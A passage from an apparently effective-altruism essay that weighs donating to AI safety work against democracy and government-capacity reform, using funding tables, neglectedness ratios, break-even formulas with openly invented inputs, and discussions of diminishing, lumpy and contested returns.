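| US democracy | 2021–22 | $2.7–3.4 billion a year | Foundations | Griffin and colleagues |
| US democracy, wider definition | 2022 | $9.7 billion | Foundations, donor-advised funds and other grantmakers | The Chronicle of Philanthropy |
| Election reform | – | no reliable total | Part of US democracy giving | – |
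| US government capacity | decade to about 2022 | $48 million a year | Foundations | Stanford Social Innovation Review |
| Recoding America Fund | six years from 2025 | $20 million a year | Fundraising target | FedScoop |
| Forecasting research | – | no reliable total | – | – |
| US democracy aid | before 2025 | about $3 billion a year | Government aid, since mostly ended | Reynolds and Salas-Castro |
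| Governance aid | 2024 | about $22.4 billion | Wealthy donor countries, including aid to Ukraine | OECD, derived |
| Governance aid | 2026 | about $13.5 billion | The same, projected | OECD, derived |

### How the ratio changes with what we count

We can now test Ord's ratio of tens of thousands to one by comparing AI safety donations with several versions of "broad" work:

| What counts as general work | Amount a year | Compared with AI safety in 2025 | Compared with AI safety in 2026 |
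|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy for US government capacity | $48 million | one-twelfth as much | one thirty-ninth as much |
| Philanthropy for US democracy | $2.7–3.4 billion | 5 to 6 times as much | 1.5 to 1.8 times as much |
| The same, on the wider definition | $9.7 billion | 17 times | 5 times |
| Wider definition plus 2026 governance aid | $23.2 billion | 41 times | 13 times |
| The whole US federal budget | roughly $7 trillion | 12,000 times | 3,800 times |

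The largest and smallest figures in the last column differ by a factor of about 150,000. That is a gap of more than ten points on 80,000 Hours' neglectedness scale, far above the four-point lead the organisation looks for in a ranking. A donor can therefore make either AI-specific work or general institutional improvement look far more neglected by choosing what to count.

Only whole government budgets produce a ratio like Ord's. Most of that money pays for pensions, health care and defence, and the people who spend it aren't trying to improve how government decides. Some spending does have that aim, such as employing auditors, training managers and replacing old computer systems. If such work took 1% of the federal budget, it would cost $70 billion, or 38 times what AI safety donors expect to give in 2026. The 1% is an invented figure, but counting only this work is probably the best way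 to think about "all reform spending", and it gives a ratio of tens to one, not tens of thousands.

If we count only philanthropy, the funding gap has almost closed. A ratio of 1.5 to 1.8 is too small to decide most choices between the two fields, since donors often disagree by more than that about how effective a project is. A donor who thinks democracy work is twice as effective as AI work at equal funding should now prefer democracy work if the value of the next dollar halves when a field's funding doubles, as in the steepest case considered earlier.

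The first row compares government capacity, which is a small part of general work, with the whole of AI safety, so it isn't a strong argument for general work. An extra $1 million adds 2% to giving for government capacity and only 0.05% to giving for AI safety, but if we narrow general work to one part, we should narrow AI safety too. METR and Apollo Research, two independent groups that test AI models, had about 50 staff between them in 2025. At an assumed $200,000 a person, they would cost $10 million a year, or perhaps $20 million with computing. On those figures, independent testing looks more neglected than government capacity. For the donor's two applicants, the fair comparison is between independent testing and campaigns to change voting systems, but there is no reliable total for those campaigns.

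### Why spending on AI development is the wrong comparison

Campaigners often compare safety spending with what companies spend on building AI. For instance, Microsoft's 2023 agreement to invest $10 billion in OpenAI was worth about 300 times the estimated cost of the four companies' safety teams that year. This comparison doesn't measure how neglected safety work is, because $1 million would add the same percentage to the safety field even if companies doubled their spending on data centres.

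Development spending may bring dangerous models sooner, which makes the risk larger or more urgent, and it may create new problems faster than researchers can solve the old ones. These effects belong under importance and tractability, so a donor who also counts them under neglectedness counts them twice.

The ratio can also change for reasons unrelated to safety. It rises when chips become more expensive, even if companies build no more than before. It also depends on how a company classifies work such as training a model to follow instructions, which makes the model both safer and easier to sell.

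If we applied the same method to democracy, we would compare reform groups with election campaigns, which spend far more than philanthropists give to support democracy, according to Bridgespan. Democracy would then look neglected too. Campaigns, like AI developers, can make reformers' work harder, but they don't do that work.

### What remains small

Some areas of AI safety receive very little money, despite the large totals for the field. Corrigibility research aims to design AI systems that let people correct them or switch them off. In its first round, a fund for this research awarded a total of $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants, though larger grants elsewhere may include some of the same work. Tens of people work on AI-enabled concentration of power. If there are fifty of them and each costs $200,000 a year, the total is about $10 million a year, or 0.5% of expected donations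 for AI safety.

New projects can also struggle to get a first grant. In 2026 a $1 million funding round called grantmaking.ai received 581 applications and funded 33 of them, at about $30,000 each. Its reviewers had endorsed 91, so at least 58 endorsed projects received nothing from the round. Funding those projects at the same average amount would have cost less than $2 million.

A gap like this can close quickly when a larger funder notices it. The Long-Term Future Fund, which specialised in small grants, used to make 100 to 200 a year. It made only 20 in 2025 and closed in August 2026. By November, BlueDot Impact had made more than 1,200 grants, nearly all in 2026 and most for a few thousand dollars.

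Within general institutional improvement, government capacity is the clearest example of a small area within a large field. Stid suggests tripling its share of democracy giving to about 10%. By Griffin and colleagues' estimates, that would be $270 million to $340 million a year, less than Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in August 2026 alone. The funders Griffin and colleagues surveyed most often named election administration, media policy and misinformation as underfunded, although large majorities already supported each. Democracy support abroad has shrunk sharply since 2025. Youngs and Carothers report that the main American organisations still operate but are much smaller, and Reynolds and Salas-Castro warn that networks built over decades are close to collapse.

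## How to count general work that also reduces AI risk

The donor can use funding totals to calculate the percentage by which $1 million would increase a field's funding. To choose between the two applicants, the donor also needs to know what that increase would achieve. This is harder to estimate for general institutional work because it affects many problems at once.

### The break-even condition

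Let V be the value at stake in AI, meaning the good done by removing all of the risk. Let R be the money AI-specific work receives each year, and e the percentage of the risk that 1% more money would remove. An extra dollar increases R by 100/R percent, and each 1% increase is worth V·e/100. When we multiply these, the hundreds cancel:

value of an extra dollar of AI-specific work = V·e / R

This is the three-factor formula again, with V for importance, e for tractability and 1/R for neglectedness.

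General work has its own, larger budget, G. Let c, for carry-over, be the percentage of AI risk that 1% more general work would remove. The same 1% also solves a percentage g₁ of a second problem with V₁ at stake, g₂ of a third with V₂ at stake, and so on. An extra dollar helps with all of them, so we add up the benefits before dividing by the budget:

value of an extra dollar of general work = (V·c + V₁·g₁ + V₂·g₂ + …) / G

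General work is the better use of the dollar if the second value is larger than the first. Multiplying both by G and dividing by V gives the break-even condition:

c + (V₁·g₁ + V₂·g₂ + …) / V > e × G/R

Our donor counts only AI risk, so the terms in brackets drop out, leaving c > e × G/R. If general work has ten times the budget of AI-specific work, a 1% increase in general work must remove more than ten times as much AI risk as a 1% increase in AI-specific work to be the better use of an extra dollar.

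### The condition in 2020 and 2026

For AI safety, we can use $25 million for 2020, which is within Ord's range of $10 million to $50 million, and $1.85 billion for 2026, which is what the funders listed by Manifund expect to give. For general work, we can use philanthropy for US democracy. A round $2.5 billion for 2020 lies between Griffin and colleagues' estimates for 2017–18 and 2021–22, and $3 billion is near the middle of their 2021–22 range.

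Nobody has measured e or c, so the values here are illustrative. In its revised scoring, 80,000 Hours suggested that doubling the resources for a problem might reduce the damage by 10% to 100% if progress is easy, and by only 1% if progress is slow. If doubling AI safety funding removed about 10% of the risk, e would be roughly 0.1. We can suppose that 1% more democracy work removes a tenth as much AI risk as 1% more AI safety funding, which makes c 0.01.

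| | About 2020 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety funding (R) | $25 million | $1.85 billion |
| US democracy philanthropy (G) | $2.5 billion | $3 billion |
| Funding ratio (G/R) | 100 | 1.6 |
| Share of AI risk removed by $1 million of AI-specific work (e = 0.1, invented) | 0.4% | 0.0054% |
| Share of AI risk removed by $1 million of democracy work (c = 0.01, invented) | 0.0004% | 0.00033% |
| Advantage of AI-specific work | 1,000 times | 16 times |

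On these figures the donor should choose AI-specific work in both years, but the case for it is much weaker in 2026. For democracy work to match AI-specific work in 2020, c would have had to be 10, meaning that an extra $25 million for democracy work would have removed 10% of all AI risk. The same $25 million would have doubled the field of AI safety. In 2026, c would have to be only 0.16. A donor could believe that about an unusually good reform, though it is still 16 times our invented figure.

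Keeping e at 0.1 while the field grows 74-fold means assuming that an extra dollar now achieves 1/74 as much as it did in 2020. If the value of an extra dollar were instead inversely proportional to the square root of funding, the 2026 advantage would be well over 100 times.

Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that tractability varies enormously. Suppose each doubling of resources solves another 10% of a typical problem. A problem a tenth as tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to make the same progress, while a problem ten times as tractable would be solved after one doubling. Forethought concludes that the tractability of problems we can make any progress on often differs by no more than a factor of about 100. General work would have needed an advantage that large in 2020, but now it needs a factor of only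 1.6. However, Forethought's argument applies to work aimed at a problem, and general work may not be aimed at AI risk. The argument therefore sets no lower limit on c, since a reform of city elections, for example, might do nothing about AI.

### How much benefits outside AI count

A donor with wider aims would also count what a reform does for peace, public health and everyday government. The figures in this table are all invented:

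| Problem | Value at stake | % solved by 1% more general work | Good done by 1% more general work, in hundredths of a unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk | 1,000 units | 0.01 | 10 |
| War and pandemics | 500 units | 0.02 | 10 |
| Everyday government | 900 units | 0.2 | 180 |
| Total | | | 200 |

Most of the benefit is in everyday government, which is what most reformers are trying to improve. We can now give the benefits outside AI a weight between 0, for a donor who ignores them, and 1, for a donor who counts them in full:

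| Weight on benefits outside AI | Advantage of AI-specific work about 2020 | Advantage in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 times | 16 times |
| 0.5 | 95 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.8 | 62 times | none: about equal |
| 1 | 50 times | general work is 1.2 times as good |

A donor with these estimates in 2020 would have chosen AI-specific work no matter how much they cared about schools and courts. In 2026, two donors who agree on every estimate can still choose differently if only one of them cares about those, so they should check whether they have the same goal before arguing about the evidence.

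The value at stake in AI, V, affects the answer only if other benefits count. Our donor counts only the reduction in AI risk, so V cancels out. V matters a great deal to a donor who gives the other benefits full weight. Such a donor might set V at 10,000 units instead of 1,000 to include future generations, and AI-specific work would then be 5.6 times as good as general work in 2026.

AI-specific work also has side benefits, such as better protection against hacking, and a fair comparison must include them. If these were worth a quarter as much as the reduction in AI risk, AI-specific work would again be slightly ahead of general work in 2026, even for a donor who counts all benefits.

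### Where one field ends and another begins

The funding ratio depends heavily on what we count, but counting differently doesn't by itself change what a gift achieves. Suppose we split AI safety's $1.85 billion equally among ten identical subfields. An extra $1 million adds 0.54% to one subfield's funding, compared with 0.054% to the whole field's, so each subfield looks ten times as neglected. But 1% more for a subfield is a tenth as much money as 1% more for the whole field, so it removes 0.01% of the risk instead of 0.1%. Either way, the $1 million removes 0.0054% of the risk.

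Drawing a narrower boundary around a type of work changes the answer only if that work differs from the rest of the field. Suppose independent testing receives 1% of AI safety funding, or $18.5 million. If testing were typical, 1% more of it would remove 0.001% of the risk. If 1% more removes 0.005% instead, the donor's $1 million, which increases testing funding by about 5.4%, removes 0.027% of the risk. That is five times as much as an average gift to AI safety. The extra value comes from testing being better than average at the margin, perhaps because other funders have overlooked it.

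Linsefors and Ace (2023) argue in *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* that donors should measure the money going to a particular solution instead of the problem. For example, they write that funders spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year trying to prevent nuclear war, but only a small fraction of that on finding food that people could grow if smoke from a war blocked the sun. Forethought similarly describes AI-enabled coups as a neglected part of the well-known problem of autocracy.

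Their advice is useful as long as donors don't treat the small total as proof of a good opportunity. In the discussion below the essay, Carl Shulman considers a programme that gives the same amount of cash to everyone in a country of a billion people. The part of the programme that covers one town of 1,000 people has a millionth of the impact and is a million times as neglected, so the two differences cancel out.

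It's also easy to get the facts about a small field wrong. Linsefors and Ace offer rainforest protection as a neglected answer to climate change, but a reader replied that natural solutions are among the best-funded parts of climate philanthropy. Another reader, who works in biotechnology, warned that a solution may be neglected for a reason. A company that makes sensors from aptamers, molecules that bind to specific other molecules, has almost no competitors if we count only aptamer companies, but many if we count everyone who sells tests for the same substances. Similarly, a group might be the only one promoting a particular ballot design, yet compete with every other voting reform group for the attention of the same few legislators.

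Drawing the boundary too widely is also misleading. One participant in that discussion suggested that all of Alphabet's operating costs in 2022, $203 billion, could count as AI safety spending, since programmers work to get code to do what they want. Shulman answered that spending on AI safety as such was a few hundred million dollars. If we used the larger figure for R, we would also have to estimate what 1% more of everything Alphabet does would achieve, and we couldn't use that estimate to judge a testing group.

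The same goes for democracy work. The wider count from The Chronicle of Philanthropy raises the 2026 funding ratio from 1.6 to 5, but 1% of that larger field is $97 million instead of $30 million. If the added projects reduce AI risk as much per dollar as the rest, c rises proportionally and the comparison doesn't change. If they don't reduce it at all, c stays at 0.01 and general work looks less than a third as good, even though the voting campaign is the same.

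Counting American government aid for democracy has a similar effect on the ratio. Reynolds and Salas-Castro say this aid was most of the money in the field before the cuts of 2025. If we count it, at about $3 billion a year, alongside the $3 billion from philanthropy, the field has lost up to half its money and looks up to twice as neglected. Groups that lost their grants may now have excellent unfunded projects. But a campaign to change how one American state votes never received foreign aid, so the cuts don't make it more neglected.

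These examples favour comparing projects over comparing fields, but Benjamin Todd and Shulman both think the choice of problem usually matters more than the choice of project. Shulman points out that giving cash to very poor people does roughly 100 times as much direct good as the same spending by people in rich countries, by GiveWell's estimates, while bed nets do more than 1,000 times as much. Choosing whom to help accounts for a factor of roughly 100, and choosing nets over cash adds only another factor of about ten.

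The 2020 ratio of 100 to 1 was a gap of that kind, and few reform projects could have been good enough to overcome it. At 1.6 to 1, the gap between the fields is smaller than the tenfold difference between nets and cash. If projects to reduce AI risk vary that much, a donor in 2026 should spend more time comparing applicants than fields.

People choosing a career still have reason to think about whole fields. Todd describes problems as clusters of solutions that need similar knowledge and contacts. A narrow cluster suits a donor making one grant this year, but someone planning for 20 years can't know which solution will be best by then.

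### Technical fixes and institutions that adopt them

So far we have treated e and c as fixed, but progress in one field can change what the other achieves, as in the earlier example of tests and the institutions that act on their warnings. Suppose there's a 20% chance that researchers find a technical fix for dangerous behaviour in AI models, and an independent 30% chance that institutions get developers to adopt it. Raising the chance of adoption from 30% to 35% increases the chance that a fix is both found and adopted from 6% to 7%.

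Now suppose years of research raise the chance of finding the fix to 60%. The same five-point institutional improvement then raises the chance of success from 18% to 21%, three times the earlier gain. If 1% more democracy work still improves adoption by the same amount, c triples, and the 16-fold advantage of AI-specific work in 2026 shrinks to about five. Growth in AI safety funding may therefore strengthen the case for general work both by making AI safety less neglected and by producing more findings that depend on good institutions.

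If institutions instead got worse and the chance of adoption fell from 30% to 15%, each gain in technical research would be worth half as much. A donor who expects institutions to decline should therefore lower the estimate for the testing group.

Forethought uses a model with the same structure to compare two ways of helping the long-term future. It multiplies survival, the chance that we get through this century without losing nearly all value, by quality, which is how good the future will be if we do, as a share of the best we could realistically achieve. If survival is 80% and quality is 10%, adding one percentage point to quality does eight times as much good as adding one to survival, because the point of quality is multiplied by 0.8 and the point of survival by 0.1. Where to give also depends on the cost of each point, which may be far higher for one than for the other. Forethought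 guesses that work on quality is 10 to 100 times less tractable, but that it is also more neglected, which roughly makes up for this.

The model also shows how using averages can overstate the value of preventing a catastrophe when the two factors aren't independent. In Forethought's example, the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. In the well-run world, the risk of catastrophe is 2% and the future will reach 19% of its potential. In the badly run world, those figures are 38% and 1%. The average potential is 10%, but if somebody prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, we are probably in the badly run world, and the expected potential falls to 1.9%. Preventing the catastrophe is then worth about a fifth of what we would estimate from the averages.

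Our donor should make a similar adjustment for the testing group, because its findings would make the most difference at careless developers, which are the least likely to act on them. If adoption is 30% on average but only 10% among developers whose models have serious undiscovered dangers, the donor should use 10%.

Some projects work on both factors. Manifund describes a prize of $5 million to $20 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund for getting leading AI developers to inspect one another's models. Inspectors would look for security problems before a model's release, such as ways it could escape its test environment. To win, a group would need both technical methods worth using and companies willing to let a rival's inspectors in.

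But institutions and research can also make each other less valuable. Food research for a nuclear winter becomes less valuable if diplomats make nuclear war less likely. A reform that helps developers adopt safety research makes the testing group more valuable, but a treaty that reliably stopped companies from building the most dangerous models would make the group less valuable, because testers would have less to find.

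### Direct estimates instead of three factors

John Halstead, drawing on work at Founders Pledge, argues that the effective altruism community relies too much on importance, tractability and neglectedness. Under the definitions 80,000 Hours uses, the three factors together give the marginal value, so Halstead asks why we would estimate them separately. Donors who can estimate a gift's effect directly don't need to work out the size of the whole problem or the total spending on it, or assume that returns diminish.

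Halstead's examples include a calculation by the economist Lant Pritchett that doesn't require an estimate of how neglected economics is. Pritchett supposes that the world has 40,000 economists, each costing $150,000 a year, so fifty years of economics would cost $300 billion. China's change of economic strategy produced an extra $14 trillion of output. A good aid programme that gives very poor households assets and training returns about $1.70 per dollar, or $510 billion on the same budget. Economics would therefore have been the better investment if all that work had made China's change 4 percentage points more likely, since 4% of $14 trillion is $560 billion.

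Institutional reform suits this approach because it also tends to involve a small chance of a large change. For the voting campaign, the donor could estimate how much $1 million raises the chance of winning, then how much a win would reduce AI risk. If the gift raised the chance of winning by 2 percentage points and a win removed 0.05% of AI risk, the gift would remove 0.001% of the risk in expectation. For the testing group, a 5% chance of fixing a danger that accounts for 0.1% of AI risk would remove 0.005%. These inputs are invented, but to prefer the campaign with the others unchanged, the donor would have to believe that a win would remove more than 0.25% of AI risk, or that the $1 million would raise the chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points.

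Defenders of the three factors reply that the separate questions are often easier to answer. Most people have no sense of what $1,000 does for technical AI safety, but they can say more about how good it would be to solve the problem, how much of it twice as many researchers might solve, and how much funders now spend. A reader can also spot a questionable assumption, such as that doubling the budget would remove 90% of AI risk, more easily when it is stated separately than when it is part of a single figure for the value of $1,000.

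Splitting an estimate into factors can introduce an error if the factors are related. Suppose a small field is equally likely to be promising or hard. If it's promising, it receives $20 million, and 1% more money solves 0.2% of the problem. If it's hard, others have stayed away, so it receives only $2 million, and 1% more money solves 0.02%. An extra $1 million solves 1% of the problem in either case. But if we average each factor first, the $1 million appears to add 27.5% to the budget, with each 1% solving 0.11% of the problem, for a total of about 3%. This estimate is about three times too high because it ignores that the field may be neglected because it's hard.

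Michael Plant thinks the two methods are closer than Halstead suggests. In *Understanding and evaluating EA's cause prioritisation*, a chapter from a doctoral thesis, Plant argues that we can judge a whole problem only when we know something about all its solutions. We can rule a problem out if nothing will solve it, if others will solve it whatever we do, or if it's too small to matter. Otherwise, any estimate of tractability depends on particular solutions, even if we haven't written them down. Saying that AI is a higher priority than democracy means that the best AI projects we know of do more good per dollar than the best democracy projects.

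Plant says a donor making a direct estimate must also consider neglectedness. To know what the voting campaign would achieve with $1 million, the donor has to know whether someone else would have paid for it. Michael Dickens disagrees with Plant about the method's scope, saying the three factors work better for assessing problems than solutions.

Plant also warns that people who dismiss a whole problem tend not to look at it again, so they miss any good solution they overlooked the first time. Someone who ruled out democracy work in 2020 because it had 100 times the funding of AI safety could make that mistake today. The three factors are a reasonable way to decide which fields to investigate, provided we update the figures. Halstead's approach is better for choosing between two actual applicants, because the donor has to ask what each one would do with the money.

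### When one project seems best for everything

Gregory Lewis warns against trusting claims that one option is best for two different things. In his example, Oliver says that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor replies that she cares mainly about human welfare, Oliver says the opera is best for that too. She has reason to suspect that he started with the opera and looked for arguments afterwards. We should be similarly wary when a campaigner who has spent ten years on voting reform learns about AI and concludes that voting reform is also the best AI safety project.

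Lewis's argument holds even if the two goals don't conflict. Fast servers tend to be good at tennis, but the fastest server isn't the best player, because other skills matter too. Similarly, many reforms will be almost as good for democracy as the best one, and one of those is likely to have some other feature that makes it better at reducing AI risk. Among the very best options, the two goals may also conflict. A reformer who cared only about democracy might choose the state where a win would change the most seats, while one who cared only about AI risk might give up on elections and campaign for legislators to have the power to inspect military AI systems.

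Even closely related goals, such as reducing air pollution and limiting climate change, can have very different best options. Replacing coal with gas cuts air pollution by a factor of about 15 but carbon emissions only by a factor of two. Removing sulphur from diesel helps people's lungs a lot but does very little for the climate.

It is less surprising for one option to be best for two goals when there are few options, when the goals are strongly related, or when a few options are far better than all the others. Reformers could appeal to the last condition and argue that if a reform would transform how a government makes every kind of decision, it could also be the best option for AI. They would then need to show that it reduces AI risk a lot compared with the alternatives, not just that it has some effect.

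Lewis acknowledges that Oliver could be biased and still be right. People who work on a cause also get asked to defend it, so they may be presenting the best case for it without being sure they believe it. The warning applies to both sides, since a testing group that says its work is also the best way to protect democracy is making Oliver's argument. Lewis couldn't think of good examples of such arguments among people who work on the far future, and admits that personal bias may be the reason.

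The donor can test the campaign's claim by asking what changed when its leaders began to care about AI. If they moved to a different state, chose a different reform or started working with the committees that will write AI laws, they have probably thought about which version of their work would reduce AI risk most. If they kept the same plan and only added a paragraph about AI to their application, the donor should set c close to zero until they give evidence for a higher figure.

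A donor who can look directly for projects that reduce AI risk will usually do better than one who picks the most successful democracy project. Some people argue that when evidence about AI risk is so speculative, a project with a proven effect on something related deserves extra credit. That's reasonable if the donor knows nothing else, but even then the most successful democracy project is only the best available guess, and probably a wrong one.

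Reformers have an easier case if they claim only that their work helps both to reduce AI risk and to improve democracy. But a donor who cares about both goals could still do more good with two separate grants. Suppose $1 million for the best AI project does 10 units of good on AI and 1 on democracy, the best democracy project does the reverse, and a combined project does 5 on each. Splitting the money equally between the two specialized projects does 5.5 on each, so the combined project would have to do more than that to justify giving it the full $1 million.

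## Whether returns fall as money comes in

When AI safety funding grew 74-fold between 2020 and 2026, the advantage of AI-specific work in our invented example fell from 1,000 times to 16 times. Nearly all of that fall comes from assuming that a dollar does less good in a field that already has more money. If that assumption is wrong, neglectedness is no reason to prefer either applicant.

### Logarithmic returns

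Donors usually assume that returns are logarithmic, which means that each doubling of resources buys the same amount of progress. Suppose a field has $10 million and each doubling solves another 10% of its problem:

| Funding rises from | To | Extra progress | Progress per extra $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $20 million | 10% | 1% |
| $20 million | $40 million | 10% | 0.5% |
| $40 million | $80 million | 10% | 0.25% |
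| $1.28 billion | $2.56 billion | 10% | 0.008% |

This pattern follows from the three-factor formula if importance (I) and tractability (T) stay the same as resources (R) grow. The next dollar is then worth I × T / R, so the total value of every dollar so far is proportional to log R. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* traces the assumption that I and T stay the same to a talk by Cotton-Barratt.

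One reason to expect this is that people take the easiest opportunities first. Another applies to problems with a single solution that nobody knows the cost of. Suppose a technical fix for AI could cost anything from $10 million to $100 billion, and the true cost is as likely to fall in the lowest tenfold band as in any other. Then:

extra chance of success = log(new total / old total) / log(highest cost / lowest cost)

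The range covers four factors of ten, so each doubling of spending has about a 7.5% chance of reaching the fix (0.30 / 4). An extra $1 million raises the chance of success by 0.43 percentage points if the field has spent $25 million, but by only 0.006 points if it has spent $1.85 billion.

This formula counts all the money ever spent, while comparisons of funding usually use yearly budgets. Democracy philanthropy's yearly budget is 1.6 times that of AI safety. But foundations gave democracy causes $14.7 billion over about a decade, and Manifund's database lists $3.5 billion in AI safety grants since 2007, so the ratio of accumulated spending is at least four. Accumulated spending is the better measure for research, because results remain useful for years, but voters forget advertisements, so yearly spending is better for campaigns.

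### How much tractability varies

On 80,000 Hours' scales, neglectedness can vary between problems by a factor of a million and tractability by a factor of 10,000. But according to the claim discussed earlier, tractability realistically varies by a factor of only about 100. If that's right, neglectedness will often decide how problems rank, and anyone who thinks democracy work is 1,000 times as tractable as AI safety would need to explain why one of them is so unusual.

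The claim depends on returns being roughly logarithmic, and for some problems they aren't. Clearing a heap of rubbish costs about the same per load from start to finish. When COVID-19 appeared, raising vaccine spending from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because neither sum could get a vaccine to billions of people. Going from $100 billion to $200 billion could have made a real difference.

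It also assumes that someone knows how to attack the problem. The mathematician Richard Hamming said that nobody at Bell Labs worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, even though success would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize, because nobody had a way to attack those problems. Some people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have said something similar about the core problem of AI alignment. If they're right, another doubling of research money could achieve far less than 10%, at least until someone finds an approach.

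The claim also applies poorly to fields that have little money because progress in them is hard. For example, foreign funding rules might block good projects to reduce air pollution in China.

Part of the apparent similarity in tractability between problems may come from how we define them. Fewer than 10% of people are undernourished, so we could call hunger more than 90% solved, but people usually define the problem as feeding those who are still undernourished. If we always redefine a problem so that most of it is unsolved and we could still make progress on it, problems will look more alike in tractability than they are.

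### Lumpy benefits

Côté and Steuwer (2022) argue in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* that charity evaluators handle lumpy benefits badly. These are benefits that arrive all at once when a project crosses a threshold. For example, a campaign to change the voting system leaves it unchanged if it gets only 49% of the vote. Evaluators look at what the last dollars achieved and expect the next ones to achieve about the same, which Côté and Steuwer call "myopic marginalism". This works for bed nets, since one more net does roughly as much good as the one before, but it fails when benefits are lumpy.

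Their example is a farmer, Mnemosyne, who wants to move a lump of hardened magma out of a field. One person can't lift it, but two can, so she calls her wife, Scathach, and they move it together. Mnemosyne achieved nothing alone, and Scathach's arrival made the whole difference, although Scathach is no better a worker. If Mnemosyne then judged hired workers by what the first one could do alone, she would hire nobody and leave every other lump where it was. She should instead work out what groups of different sizes could lift and what each group would cost.

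The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, divides the result by averaging what each person adds over every possible order of arrival:

| Order of arrival | Mnemosyne adds | Scathach adds |
|---|---|---|
| Mnemosyne, then Scathach | 0 lumps | 1 lump |
| Scathach, then Mnemosyne | 1 lump | 0 lumps |
| Average (Shapley value) | ½ lump | ½ lump |

Suppose the voting campaign needs exactly $3 million, three donors could each give $1 million, and a win would remove 0.06% of AI risk. Whoever gives last adds the whole 0.06%, and each donor comes last in a third of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.02%.

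That is a fair way to share the credit, but it can mislead a donor who is deciding whether to give. The donor's $1 million adds 0.06% if the other two have already given, and nothing if they never give.

The calculation also requires information that donors seldom have, as Côté and Steuwer admit. Mnemosyne knew that the job took two people, but nobody knew how many Chinese families had to give up footbinding before the rest would follow. The custom lasted a thousand years, then ended within a generation once a large enough minority had stopped. No other country had practised it, so reformers had no earlier case to learn from. An evaluator who visited shortly before the custom ended might have recorded high costs and few benefits.

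Côté and Steuwer think we can't reliably rank lumpy projects against projects with smooth returns, so a donor may reasonably support either. A donor who dislikes unknown odds has a reason to prefer projects with measured results, but a lack of measurement doesn't show that a project fails. They suggest looking for organisations that are transparent, meet the goals they set, and have a plausible route from those goals to the intended result.

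They wrote about aid and development, where evaluators have plenty of past results to extrapolate from. Our donor has few such results for either applicant. The testing group's benefits may be lumpy too, since ten reports may change nothing and the eleventh may stop a dangerous release. Lumpiness is a reason to distrust past returns in both fields, so it doesn't by itself favour general institutional improvement.

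### A small chance of making the difference

A donor who doesn't know the threshold can estimate the chance that a gift will cross it. Suppose the voting campaign could need anything from $5 million to $25 million, with every amount equally likely, and other donors will provide $12 million. An extra $1 million then has a one-in-twenty chance of crossing the threshold. If a win would remove 0.06% of AI risk, the gift removes 0.003% in expectation.

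This works only if other donors' money puts the campaign within the uncertain range. If they give $2 million, our donor's gift brings the total to $3 million, which is certainly too little. If they give $30 million, the campaign will win anyway.

Whether returns fall depends on where the donor believes the threshold lies. If it is equally likely to lie at any dollar in the range, expected returns are constant across the range. If it is equally likely to lie within any doubling of funding, as in the example of the technical fix, expected returns are logarithmic, so each extra dollar adds less than the one before. If the donor knows the threshold, the dollar that reaches it is worth more than all the earlier ones.

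*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* warns against treating a best guess as a known threshold. A donor whose best guess is that a problem will take $13 million to solve might assume the last $1 million will make the difference, when a range that reflects the donor's uncertainty gives it a 5% chance of doing so. According to the essay, some people make this mistake about AI alignment when they argue that the world is slightly off track and one focused push would solve the problem. The essay recommends "moderate fatalism", the view that we probably won't make the difference, but even a small chance of doing so can justify the effort.

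The range is still a guess, so the donor should try several ranges. If the campaign might need as much as $105 million, the chance that the extra $1 million takes it across its threshold falls from 5% to 1%. In our earlier example, the testing group removed 0.005% of AI risk. For the campaign to remove more, that chance would have to exceed one in twelve, or about 8%.

### Why later money might do more

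*Against neglectedness* argues that donors should check whether returns fall in a particular field before treating its size as a reason not to give, because people don't always take the best opportunities first. Of 76 British animal charities on a Wikipedia list, only four seemed to focus on factory farming, which the essay considers by far the most important near-term problem in that area. A newcomer to a crowded field might therefore find excellent work that nobody has started.

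Early work can also make later work more productive. Researchers may have to spend years finding promising approaches, and an established organisation can take risks that would sink a new one. Easy opportunities also run out more slowly when the problem is large. Building a robust system of global governance involves far more tasks than eliminating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, so the same amount of money should use up a smaller share of them.

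Both fields could benefit from these effects. AI testers can now examine powerful models that didn't exist in 2020. In democracy work, many of the people Democracy Fund surveyed were disappointed with past efforts. Some of the best projects may still need money if earlier funders chose badly, but more money won't help much if the field is simply hard.

The essay adds that a few unusual people often make most of the progress on a problem, so someone choosing a career should compare what they themselves could achieve in each cause. 80,000 Hours' separate score for personal fit already allows for this. The essay also says an entrepreneur would find it strange to avoid an industry because investors had just put a lot of money into it. That comparison is weaker because entrepreneurs do worry about crowded markets.

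Some defenders say neglectedness is only a quick way to decide which fields to investigate. The essay answers that 80,000 Hours gives it the same weight as the other two factors, and that people dismiss climate change merely because it isn't neglected. A better way to use neglectedness is to assume logarithmic returns unless a field's history gives a reason not to.

### Spending that opponents answer

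The three factors work worst when people spend money on opposing efforts. *Against neglectedness* gives the example of climate activists, some of whom campaign for nuclear power and some against it. If the two sides cancel out, a count of climate spending still includes both, so the problem looks less neglected even though nobody has made progress.

A simple model shows what opposition does to returns. Suppose a side's influence on a law equals its share of all the money spent on it, and each side has spent $10 million:

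| Opponents' response to our extra $1 million | Our share of influence | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| They spend nothing more | 52.4% | 2.4 |
| They add $500,000 | 51.2% | 1.2 |
| They add $1 million | 50% | 0 |

Money that opponents match can still be useful, because the side that stops spending falls behind. But a donor who expects opponents to match an increase in full shouldn't count on any gain from it. An unmatched increase raises a side's share of total spending more when that side starts from a weaker position. If our side had $2 million against $10 million, an extra $1 million that opponents didn't match would raise its share by 6.4 percentage points.

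The economist Robin Hanson recommends avoiding these contests. He compares politics to a tug-of-war between two crowds, where one more person hardly moves the rope but someone who pulls it sideways meets little resistance. In AI policy, the crowds might be fighting over how strictly to regulate companies. A sideways pull might be a permanent budget for the American testing centre, which an otherwise divided House committee supported unanimously.

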